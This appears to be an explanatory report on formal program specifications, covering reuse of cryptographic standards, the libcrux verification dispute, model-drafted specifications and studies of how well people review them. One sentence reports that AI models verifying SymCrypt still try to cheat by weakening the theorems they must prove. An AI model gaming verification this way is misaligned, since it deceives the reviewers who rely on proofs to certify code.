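An organisation with too few people who can write specifications can sometimes reuse existing ones. Even the four-line sorting contract reuses `List.Perm` from Lean's own library.

Much larger specifications can serve many programs in the same way. A formal model of a processor describes what each instruction does, so it applies to any program that runs on that processor. A formal definition of a programming language, such as CompCert's definition of C, applies to any program in that language. Mathlib, a mathematics library that Lean's users maintain, defines the polynomials and finite fields used in cryptography. CSLib is a recent attempt to build a similar library for computer science, though *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still at an early stage.

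Cryptographic algorithms have published standards, mostly from the US standards institute NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues note in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that these bodies typically write their standards in English with formulas and pseudocode, which is often unsuitable for formal verification. Before code can be verified against such a standard, somebody has to turn the text into a formal specification.

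### From a published standard to verified Rust

SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified its Rust code and some experimental additions, as they describe in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). One of the algorithms they verified is ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST's standard for it is FIPS 203.

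The team transcribed the standard into Lean line by line. One part of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform (NTT), converts a list of 256 numbers into a form that makes multiplying polynomials faster. These are the three lines of its innermost loop, with the notation slightly simplified:

| Standard | Lean |
|---|---|
| t ← zeta · f[j + len] | `let t := zeta * f[j + len]` |
| f[j + len] ← f[j] − t | `f := f.set (j + len) (f[j] - t)` |
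| f[j] ← f[j] + t | `f := f.set j (f[j] + t)` |

The arithmetic is modulo 3,329, so every result lies between 0 and 3,328. Suppose f[j] is 5, f[j + len] is 2 and zeta is 17. Then t is 34, the second line stores 5 − 34 = −29, which becomes 3,300, and the third line stores 39. If someone swapped the last two lines, the program would store 39 − 34 = 5 instead of 3,300.

Reviewers compare the Lean specification with the standard side by side. To make this easy, the team keeps every loop from the standard, even where Lean has a shorter way to write it. If a proof needs the shorter version, they prove separately that the two versions are equivalent. They also write the specification independently of the Rust code, so that details of the program don't slip into it.

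The team then runs the specification, which is much slower than the Rust code, on the official test vectors, which are inputs published with their correct outputs. This would almost certainly expose a mistake like the swapped lines. The team also proves theorems about the specification. For example, they proved that the NTT pseudocode carries out the mathematical transformation that the standard describes in words, and that decryption fails no more often than the standard claims. Those failures are far too rare to measure with test vectors.

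To link the specification to the code, a tool called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate version of the program, and another called Aeneas translates it into Lean. AI agents then prove that the translated program gives the results the specification requires. Charon and Aeneas are part of the trusted base.

This process exposed a bug in existing Rust code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. One function should return 255 if two lists of numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The code shifted a value by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned 1 for some unequal lists, such as [0] and [257]. Ho and colleagues call the bug dangerous because the program could then return a value that depends on a secret.

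The standard for SHA-3, a family of hash functions that compute a fingerprint of some data, doesn't cover everything SymCrypt does. It defines the output only for a complete input, but SymCrypt also lets programs supply the input and collect the output in pieces. The team had to specify this behavior themselves, by keeping a record of every byte that had gone in or come out. While verifying it, they found that SymCrypt could return a few wrong bytes when a program collected the output in pieces of certain lengths. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently through testing.

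### How much people have to read

Ho and colleagues count the lines in each part of their work, leaving out comments and blank lines in the code.

| Component | Text of the standard | Specification | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| ML-DSA (digital signatures) | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| Processor instructions | not counted | 406 | 1,957 | 2,774 |
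| All nine components | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

The specification is about a sixth as long as the Rust code, and the proofs are 44 times as long as the specification. However, reviewers also have to read the theorem about each function that other programs can call, which the specification's 2,827 lines don't include. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to cheat by weakening these theorems. Microsoft now generates web pages that display each theorem's preconditions, postconditions and remaining assumptions, so developers can check them without opening Lean.

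At the start of the project, the team took about six months to verify the NTT part of ML-KEM. Now an agent takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole new algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing the result. Models and tools both improved in the meantime, and the team doesn't try to separate the effects of the two.

The team based their processor models on manufacturers' manuals. They modelled 133 operations, most of them special instructions that speed up cryptography. For 122 of these, they wrote ordinary Rust code that follows the manual's pseudocode, and they could test this code against a real chip. They described the behaviour of the other 11 with axioms, for example that an instruction performs one round of the AES cipher as the AES standard defines it. They plan to contribute the models to Aeneas so that other projects can use them.

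### The Ethereum project's shared libraries

A zkEVM runs programs for the Ethereum blockchain and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran them correctly, so others don't have to rerun them. The Ethereum Foundation is funding work to verify the code that produces these proofs. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe their part of this work in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They took specifications from two shared Lean libraries, ArkLib and CompPoly, and wrote their own only where neither had a suitable definition. ArkLib defines the cryptographic protocols, and CompPoly defines polynomials and finite fields in a form that computers can calculate with.

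One imported definition describes folding, a step that halves the length of a polynomial. For example, the even powers of 1 + 2*X* + 3*X*² + 4*X*³ give 1 + 3*Y* and the odd powers give 2 + 4*Y*, where *Y* is *X*². Folding with the number 10 multiplies the odd part by 10 and adds the even part, which gives 21 + 43*Y*.

The Rust function never receives the polynomial. It gets only the values *f*(*x*) and *f*(−*x*), along with the folding number β, and calculates

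(*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) + β · (*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*)) / *x*) / 2.

For *x* = 1 the two values are 10 and −2, so the result is (8 + 120) / 2 = 64, which matches 21 + 43. The real code works modulo a prime number. Klaus and colleagues proved that the function's result matches ArkLib's definition whenever the inputs are within range.

The handwritten specifications were based on the Rust code. Each is a mathematical function that mirrors the program's calculation. Such a function is quick to write, but it can copy the program's mistakes. ArkLib's definition avoids this because it describes folding in general.

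Reuse still took work. AI provers needed people to direct them to the right results in Mathlib before they could connect the Rust function to ArkLib's definition. The tools and libraries also required different versions of Lean, so Klaus and colleagues couldn't combine them in one project until the maintainers agreed on common versions.

### What sharing saves

Suppose a specification takes *F* days to write and review, *n* teams use it, and each team needs *c* days to check that it fits their program. If the teams split the writing and reviewing evenly, each team spends *F*/*n* + *c* days. Here are the results for made-up values of *F* = 20 and *c* = 2.

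| Teams | Days per team |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 2.2 |

A team that wrote its own specification would spend 20 days. A team that shared one would still spend at least *c* days, which includes work such as specifying SymCrypt's piece-by-piece interface or connecting a function to ArkLib. If *c* were 15, ten teams sharing a specification would save only 3 days each.

Sharing also makes careful review practical. If 100 teams share a specification, spending 100 days on it instead of 20 would raise the average time per team from 2.2 days to 3.

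The main risk of reusing a specification is that one error reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose any specification has a 2% chance of a serious error. If 100 teams each write their own, two of them will have an error on average. If they share one, the average is still two, but there is a 98% chance that no team has an error and a 2% chance that all 100 do. Better review can reduce that 2%, and a shared specification has more users who might notice a mistake, unless they all assume that someone else has checked.

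Teams often share a standard but not its formal version. Almeida and colleagues used one formal version of the draft ML-KEM standard both to prove the algorithm secure and to verify two fast implementations, but they wrote it for the proof assistant EasyCrypt. Ho and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, and they report that other groups have verified ML-KEM code with Isabelle, HOL Light and F\*. Writing separate versions repeats a lot of work, though people can compare them to find errors.

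### The dispute over libcrux

One of those versions, in libcrux, led to a public argument in 2026. Libcrux is Cryspen's Rust library, which Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use. *Roughly one in twelve* puts Signal's daily users at about 40 million.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* says that the firm, which audits cryptographic software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries on 5 February. (Cryspen spun off CE Labs in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).) A week later Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), which discussed two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and stated, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by reporting three more errors, two of them in the ML-KEM specification.

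One error is in the rounding. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. To expand *y*, the standard requires 3,329 · *y* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round this way by adding half the divisor, 2^(*d* − 1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the shortening step, where the divisor is 3,329.

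| *d* | *y* | Result the standard requires | Result of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Anyone can check this by hand using the formula Symbolic Software quotes. The firm slightly overstates the error when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input. When *d* is 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

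The other specification error was in encryption, where the specification added a polynomial in NTT form to polynomials in ordinary form without first converting it back. The third error was a false lemma (a minor result used in a larger proof), which stated that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit.

Symbolic Software agrees that the Rust code was right where the specification was wrong, so these two errors didn't give users wrong results. The errors had been in the specification since August 2024, and the firm says they went unnoticed because the project's settings made F\* accept the proofs connecting the code to the specification without checking them.

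The firm also argues that complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. But the code and the specification disagreed, so anyone trying to complete the proofs would have got stuck and probably found the errors. Running the specification on official test vectors, as the SymCrypt team does, would very likely have exposed them too.

In a reply written before these claims, Bhargavan made the more general defence that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the code it covers, that people still have to review and test the rest, and that libcrux is a pre-release library whose repository records what the team has proved. Symbolic Software disputes those records, which list the code containing the false lemma as fully verified.

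Cryspen has since narrowed its claims. In January 2025 it told customers that verification gave them the "highest level of assurance" that libcrux was "free of bugs". By April 2026, its *libcrux library* claimed only to eliminate certain kinds of bug from "large sections of its codebase".

Bhargavan also describes an older library, HACL\*, whose code is in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in specifications and had to change the code and proofs as well. This is the more dangerous case, because the proofs had succeeded. Bhargavan doesn't say whether the faulty code had reached users.

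An error in a processor model can affect many proofs, since every proof about code that uses an instruction relies on the model's description of that instruction. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) claims that a wrong description of some Intel instructions made libcrux's proofs for ML-DSA unsound.

Most of the reported bugs were still in unverified code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so the count is not independent, but it fits Bhargavan's experience and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems.

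### What VeriBase builds

More kinds of software might have something to reuse if AI could build shared libraries automatically. VeriBase, developed by Zhang and colleagues, builds Lean libraries from solved programming tasks. It solved 3,835 of 4,191 tasks, then generalised the solutions and merged those that overlapped. For example, one solution sorted numbers by their last digit. VeriBase turned that solution's insertion step into a function that works with any sorting rule, and generalised the theorem that inserting an item neither loses nor copies anything. The finished library has 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems, and cost about $431 in model fees.

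Across three benchmarks and three models, the library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0%. Merging the solutions was essential. In a test on one benchmark, a model solved 85% of the tasks with the full system, 65% with an unmerged library, and 69% with no library.

VeriBase supplies reusable code and proofs, not reusable specifications. It deliberately leaves out the definitions that state what each task requires, and the model worked from a fixed specification in every test. People could use some of the library's functions in a specification, such as one that checks whether a list reads the same in both directions, but they would still have to decide that this is what they want. VeriBase speeds up the part of the work that AI already does best. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 5.5 has proved every theorem derived from one of the three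 benchmarks without the library.

### Software with little to reuse

Cryptography, compilers, processors, network protocols and file formats have standards because products from different organisations have to work together. These standards already define correct behaviour, so a team verifying a program can start from them.

Business applications have few such standards, because many of their rules apply to only one company. When a customer returns an item bought partly with a voucher, no published document specifies whether the shop should refund cash or issue another voucher. Even a large company may have no standard to reuse for a new product. Amazon's Cedar team had to write its own model because it had invented the language.

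A business application can still reuse specifications for some of its parts. The shop can use an existing specification for encryption or sorting, and a payroll program can take its tax rates from published law. But *n* is 1 for the shop's refund rule, so someone in the company has to write that specification or approve a draft.

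## Letting a model draft the specification

The shop could ask a model to draft its refund rule from a plain English description. The model would finish in minutes, but its draft could leave out half of the request and still compile.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in real software. It uses 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. Each issue has a fix that the project's developers accepted and a set of tests that the fix passes. Claude Opus 4.8 had to resolve each issue by editing the project's code, without seeing the fix or the tests. Ma and colleagues varied what else the model received and whether it had to write a specification.

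### From a bug report to a formal statement

One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that the density axis of one style of histogram didn't stretch to fit the whole plot. The report doesn't mention what any function should calculate, so the model has to work that out. Drafting goes roughly like this:

1. The model looks for the behaviour at fault. Matplotlib calculates a box around the plotted points, but it was using a simplified set of points, so the box could miss some of them.
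2. The model chooses how to represent the data. Here a point is a pair of fractions, and the result is either four limits or, for an empty plot, nothing.
3. It writes the conditions that the result must meet.
4. It writes axioms about existing functions that the new code calls. Here it assumes that the simplifying function has a setting that returns every point in the original order.
5. It writes a program, runs the verifier and revises its work until the verifier accepts it.

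This is the resulting specification in Lean:

```lean
def problem_spec (verts : List (Rat × Rat))
    (result : Option (Rat × Rat × Rat × Rat)) : Prop :=
  match result with
  | none => verts = []
  | some (xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax) =>
      verts ≠ [] ∧
      (∀ v ∈ verts, xmin ≤ v.1 ∧ v.1 ≤ xmax ∧
                    ymin ≤ v.2 ∧ v.2 ≤ ymax) ∧
      (∃ a ∈ verts, a.1 = xmin) ∧ (∃ b ∈ verts, b.1 = xmax) ∧
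      (∃ c ∈ verts, c.2 = ymin) ∧ (∃ d ∈ verts, d.2 = ymax)
```

`Rat` is the type of fractions, `v.1` and `v.2` are a point's horizontal and vertical positions, and `∃` means "there is". If the points are (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 0), and the simplified set leaves out (1, 5), the old code would return a box of height 0. That breaks the condition beginning with `∀`, which requires every point to lie inside the box. The last four conditions require each side of the box to touch a point. Without them, a program that added a wide margin on every side would pass.

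The specification describes the box but not the axis, so anyone approving it would have to know that a correct box determines the axis.

The choice of representation in step 2 also matters. Nagini, one of the three verifiers in the study, checks Python code annotated with preconditions and postconditions. In 186 of the 500 Nagini specifications, the drafting agents represented text in a way that ignored its content. This works for bugs that don't depend on the characters in the text, but such a specification can't express any requirement about those characters.

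### Writing a specification compared with receiving one

The other two verifiers were Lean and Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean that relies on an automated solver. An issue counts as resolved if the model's edit passes the hidden tests. Where the verifiers' results differed, the table shows the range.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the project's code | 85.0% |
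| The same, with a verifier and instructions to write a specification first | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and the names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| The issue, the code, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing its own specification didn't help the model, even though it processed more than twice as much text with Nagini as it did unaided. This makes sense, because the model had no new information and could repeat any misreading of the issue in both the specification and the program. With Nagini, the model had to produce a verified program as well as an edit, but in about three-quarters of its attempts it edited the project's code before it had a verified program. In those attempts, the specification probably described a decision the model had already made.

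With a correct specification, the model resolved about 95% of the issues. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change. The specification added 6.9 percentage points beyond that information in the main results, but only about 4 in the appendix's four repeated runs with Nagini, because the model did better there with the function names alone. Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference, so 4 to 7 points is a fairer estimate than either figure alone.

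Specifications in structured English worked at least as well on this measure. They listed numbered requirements such as "when an object qualifies for fast deletion, the software shall clear its identifier". With them, the model resolved 97.8% of the issues, so the gain in passing tests seems to come from the information in the specification rather than from the formal language.

Formal language is useful because a verifier can check the result. The hidden tests missed many faults. When model auditors looked for inputs on which an unaided fix behaved differently from the developers' fix, the pass rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe this drop as about a quarter of the fixes that passed the tests, but both percentages are of all 500 issues. The auditors overturned 134 of the 425 fixes that had passed, or 32%.

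A similar audit of the fixes based on English specifications lowered their pass rate from 97.8% to 80.0%. For fixes based on formal specifications, requiring the program to verify lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points on average. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing the tests and being correct. They are more cautious in their appendix, because the auditors never examined the fixes that a verifier had accepted. The two groups therefore faced different checks, and an audit might have found faults in the verified fixes too.

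### What the drafts left out

In a separate test, the model received only the issue and the code, and had to write a specification and a program that satisfied it. The programs nearly always verified, with at least 499 of 500 doing so in each of four runs with Nagini. Three model auditors then examined each specification for five properties. They could run candidate programs through the verifier and call the project's real functions to test the axioms. A specification passed only if a majority accepted all five properties. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean, an average of 56%.

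| Property | What the auditors looked for | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound axioms | An assumption about existing code that is false, or that describes code the fix has to change | 1.9% |
| Admissibility | A precondition that excludes inputs the corrected code should handle | 3.1% |
| Soundness | A correct program that fails the specification, which makes it too strong | 13.1% |
| Completeness | A wrong version of a described function that passes, which makes the specification too weak | 3.9% |
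| Faithfulness, or coverage of intent | Behaviour the issue asks for that the specification leaves out | 42.5% |

Completeness and coverage of intent are easy to confuse. Suppose a user reports that a chart program cuts off points when it saves a chart as a PDF or PNG. A draft specification might describe the PNG function perfectly but omit the PDF function. The draft is complete because no incorrect PNG function could satisfy it, but it lacks coverage because a program that fixes only the PNG function would also satisfy it.

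Coverage is probably the most common failure because a missing function leaves nothing to prove, so the verifier doesn't flag it. With Nagini, 95% of the specifications that failed the audit failed on coverage, and for 56% it was the only fault.

The model's drafts also varied a lot between attempts. Over four runs with Nagini, it wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the issues and at least once for 72%. A single draft was acceptable for about 50%. Asking for several drafts would help if someone could recognise a good one.

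Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications that the model wrote while fixing the issues. The auditors, who didn't see the fixes or know whether they worked, rejected 92.3% of the specifications that went with failed fixes and 50.5% of those that went with successful ones. Difficult issues may cause both bad specifications and bad fixes, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. But because about half of the successful fixes came with a rejected specification, the fact that a verified program passes its tests is weak evidence that its specification is complete.

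### What counted as a correct specification

Agents drafted all 500 correct specifications, with access to the developers' fix, the old code and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues then accepted a specification only if the corrected program satisfied it, the old program failed it, and other models found no fault in it. The accepted specifications also rejected versions of the program with small deliberate errors, a check known as mutation testing. The researchers themselves inspected only some of the 500.

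The study therefore shows that a correct specification is valuable, but not that a human must write it or that a model can write one for new software, where there is no accepted fix to look at.

A correct specification can reveal the whole fix, as in one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A function returned a list of thresholds for sorting predictions into two groups, and the first threshold could be above 1, which makes no sense for a probability. The user suggested limiting every threshold to 1. The developers instead made the first threshold infinite, to mark the point at which the program puts no prediction in the positive group. The hidden tests require the infinite value, so a model that follows the user's suggestion fails, while a model that receives the correct specification is given the required value.

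Ma and colleagues tried to remove such hints, but allowed them where removing them would have made the specification wrong. This happened in 17 of the 500 specifications for Nagini, 37 for Velvet and 11 for Lean. These cases are too few to explain the whole gain with Nagini or Lean, although a specification can also resolve an ambiguity without revealing the fix.

Two specifications can also both count as "correct" while covering different amounts of a program's behavior. One issue concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which should clear an object's identifier in memory when a program deletes the object from the database. One fast method of deletion skipped this step, and the fix is a single line. The Nagini specification requires the program to clear the identifier only if the deletion succeeds and to send the database just one deletion command. The Velvet specification requires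 only that the identifier ends up empty and that the reported number of deletions is unchanged. Both specifications passed every check, but a program that clears the identifier even after a failed deletion could satisfy the Velvet one.

There are other reasons for caution. The study tested only one model. The auditors were also models, and they disagreed on 18% of the Nagini specifications. The developers' fixes are public, so Claude may have seen some of them in training, which could have raised its unaided score.

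Most of the fixes were small too, with a median of four added lines. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on 242 larger tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with quite different results. Claude resolved 61.2% unaided, about 50% when it wrote its own specification, and 55.8 to 59.9% when it received a formal one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification made the model focus on the central behaviour at the expense of the rest of the change.

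Structured English raised the share to 73.1% on these tasks, but only 31.4% passed when an audit also had to find no faults. The English documents usually covered more than the formal ones, including existing behaviour that had to stay the same. For large changes, the study gives no evidence that a formal specification helps a model pass the tests.

This kind of specification describes values, so it can't describe a change that affects only names, file locations or internal structure. Ma and colleagues had to leave out 22 of the 266 tasks in the larger set for this reason.

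### Scoring drafts without reading them

If people had to read every draft specification, researchers could test only a few hundred. Instead, an expert can write a reference specification, and researchers can require a proof that the draft is equivalent to it. This test is strict, but proving equivalence may be harder than writing the specification, and the expert may have made a mistake.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* uses test cases instead. Its method, called COINS, puts a specific input and output into the draft specification and asks a model to prove in Rocq that its conditions hold. One task is to sort only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, leaving the others in place. For the input 9, 1, 1, 2, a good specification accepts the correct output 2, 1, 1, 9 and rejects a wrong one such as 9, 1, 1, 2. To show that the correct output is accepted,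 the model has to prove three things: that the output is a rearrangement of the input, that the two middle numbers haven't moved, and that 2 is no larger than 9.

The test used 164 short programming problems, with an average of 756 correct cases and 10 incorrect ones per problem. Models received each problem's description and a correct program, and wrote a specification. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% of its specifications passing, compared with 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

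These scores probably underestimate the models. The researchers also wrote their own specifications for all 164 problems and reviewed each other's work, but the best model could prove all the correct cases for only 30% of them. The human specifications were presumably much better than that score suggests, so most of the failures must have come from the proofs. Gemini's 28% is therefore close to the highest score this method could give. The method can also overestimate a model. If the proving model judges that a draft rejects a wrong output, nobody asks for a proof, so a mistaken judgement lets a weak specification through.

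*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these proofs by running the specification. But a clear specification may be impossible to run. Suppose a program must decide whether *n* is the sum of two squares. The first version below states the condition directly, but a computer that tried every pair of whole numbers would never finish if no pair worked. The second version checks only numbers up to *n*.

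```lean
-- states the condition
∃ a b : Nat, a * a + b * b = n

-- can be run
(List.range (n + 1)).any fun a =>
  (List.range (n + 1)).any fun b => a * a + b * b == n
```

The two versions agree because neither number can be larger than *n* if their squares add up to *n*. Once someone proves that they agree, the computer can run any number of tests on the second version, and the results apply to the first. For about a third of the problems, Lean could produce the second version automatically.

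Wang and colleagues built a collection of 3,037 programming puzzles this way and used test results to train models to write specifications. Before training, one model with 27 billion parameters produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 14.3% of 300 test problems. After training, it did so for 84.3%, and its score on Verina rose from 21.9% to 90.5%. An acceptable specification had to compile, pass the tests and satisfy model judges, which checked for faults such as missing requirements. Training and scoring didn't require the proof that the two versions agree, but Wang and colleagues later proved this for 99.2% of the accepted specifications.

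The three studies get very different results, mainly because they set different tasks and score them differently.

| Study | What the model received | How the study scored drafts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | An issue and a large project | Model auditors checked five properties | 56% |
| *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* | A short problem and a correct program | A model proved individual test cases | 1–28%, depending on the model |
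| Wang and colleagues | A short problem and test cases | Lean ran the tests, then model judges decided | 84%, in up to four attempts |

A programming puzzle describes one function and usually states everything it must do, but a bug report describes a symptom, and the model has to find out which functions are involved. Coverage can fail at that step, so a high score on puzzles doesn't guarantee a good draft for a real project. The models also differ, since COINS tested models from 2025 or earlier with no special training, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs for the task and allowed four attempts.

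The true share of correct specifications is probably somewhat lower than their 84%. Experts found errors in 21 of the collection's 300 test problems, all of which had passed the automatic tests and the model judges. If 7% of the trained model's accepted specifications were also wrong, the true share would be about 78%. This correction is rough because other models wrote the collection and the experts reviewed the programs as well as the specifications.

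### When a person writes and a model reviews

People can also write the specification themselves and ask a model to look for ambiguities and gaps. The model's findings are often easy to check. To show that a specification is too weak, for example, the model can write an incorrect program, and the verifier can confirm that the program satisfies the specification.

Ma and colleagues' auditors worked this way, though on specifications that other models had drafted. In the Django case, they found two wrong programs that satisfied an early version of the Nagini specification. One ignored the deletion count that the database had reported for the delete command and looked up the count separately. In real software that would need a second database query, which Django's tests forbid. The drafting agents then rewrote the specification so that no program could look up the count.

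The auditors wrote twenty more programs to attack the new version. The verifier rejected eighteen, and one couldn't be translated into a form it could read. The verifier accepted the last program, which cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. That program also passed all of Django's tests and was another correct way to do the job, so accepting it was not a fault in the specification, although it had looked like one.

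The shop's refund rule would have no such tests. Suppose the owner writes that a refund must never exceed the price paid. The model could write a program that refunds nothing and prove that it meets this requirement. The owner would see at once that another requirement is missing. If the program instead refunded the part paid by voucher as a new voucher, the owner would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

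A model can also look for ambiguities before anyone writes a formula. In the scikit-learn case, it could have asked the developers whether the first threshold is meant to be a probability or only a marker, which they could have answered in a sentence. Limiting the threshold to 1 makes sense if it is a probability, and making it infinite makes sense if it is only a marker.

None of these three studies tested models as reviewers of specifications that people had written for their own software, and the closest evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues' experts found 21 faulty problems, all of which model judges had approved, so a model's approval doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

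By trying to prove that the two versions of each specification agreed, Wang and colleagues found some of the errors that the judges had missed, in 31 of the 3,037 problems. This suggests a variant of the Cedar team's method of writing everything twice. A person could write the version that states the condition, and a model, working only from the original request, could write the version that runs. Comparing the two would still miss any mistake they share. Nine of the errors found in the expert review were shared in this way, although the same automated process had written both versions in that case.

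False alarms could also be a problem. The auditors in Ma and colleagues' study objected to about half of the specifications that came with successful fixes. Some objections were surely right, since a fix can work even when its specification leaves things out. But if a model objected to half of what a person wrote, the person would have to decide whether each objection mattered.

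## Approving a specification someone else drafted

Even if one model has drafted the shop's refund rule and another has criticised it, the owner still has to approve it. That means reading a formal statement and noticing if it differs from what the owner wants. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them statements whose faults the researchers already knew.

### Whether readers notice errors

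*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how well people judge a specification they didn't write. It recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by a GPT model, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong.

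The gap was widest for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. This was the incorrect postcondition, with simpler variable names:

```python
assert result == sorted(
    [x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` is 1, 1, 2 and `b` is 1, 4. The function should return a single 1, but the expression in square brackets keeps both copies of 1 from `a`, so the postcondition rejects the right answer. It accepts the empty list, because no number occurs once in an empty list. A program that returned the empty list for every input would pass, as with the faulty vericoding specification described earlier. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct version. On average about 14 people judged each postcondition, so both percentages are rough.

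Kaufman and colleagues called a postcondition incorrect if it was too strong, meaning that it rejected at least one right answer. Their study provides less evidence about missing requirements, which a verifier never flags. The programmers rated how completely each postcondition described the function, but for the correct postconditions, those ratings correlated only weakly (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with how many bugs the postcondition could catch.

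Approval by readers like these would still make it more likely that a draft is acceptable. If 56 of every 100 drafts are acceptable, the average in Ma and colleagues' audit, readers as accurate as those in this study would approve about 41 of those 56 and about 22 of the 44 faulty ones. About 65% of the approved drafts would then be acceptable, compared with 56% of all drafts.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a harder task in *STL*, which was to judge rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at which times. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, no plan could follow them, or some plan could follow them and lose.

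In a study by Siu and colleagues, participants judged whether specifications for playing a game were valid. They were right 45% of the time, while random guessing would have given 33%. They tended to approve specifications whether or not these were valid, and did especially badly when a specification was too weak and allowed a losing plan. The researchers suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one plan that won.

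### Reading compared with writing

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people read and write linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of moments with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Number of people | Errors in reading (formula to English) | Errors in writing (English to formula) |
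|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used the logic | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

People made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, which seems to favour approving a draft over writing one. However, when reading, they only had to explain correct formulas. Someone approving a draft also has to compare it with the request and notice what is missing.

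Readers and writers also made some of the same mistakes. The most common writing error was leaving out "always". For example, the formula for "if the red light is on, the green light is on at the next moment" constrains only the first moment unless it begins with "always". Readers tended to assume an "always" that wasn't there, and a reader with this habit would approve a formula that was missing one.

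About half of the 2021 students also misread "red until green". The formula requires the green light to come on eventually, but they thought the red light could stay on forever. Someone who misread a specification this way and approved it would be wrong about what it guaranteed, even if every symbol in it was correct.

Some studies collect opinions of drafts instead of testing whether people notice errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 master's and doctoral students rated specifications from several tools and responded well to the model-drafted ones. Kaufman and colleagues' results show why a good rating is weak evidence that a specification is correct. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people reviewed structured-English scenarios that models had drafted from food-safety law. Of their 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems, but this count doesn't measure what share of the drafts' faults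 the reviewers found.

### Whether expertise helps

Expertise seems to help with the formal language, but it doesn't make people reliable. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made about two-thirds as many errors as students. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

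Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or experience writing assertions predicted accuracy. Ordinary programming may be the wrong kind of experience. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which years of work with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training people had.

Experts also miss omissions. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The task was again to find the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to repeat, but it didn't require the result to include all the common elements, so an empty list satisfied it. An automated check found the omission.

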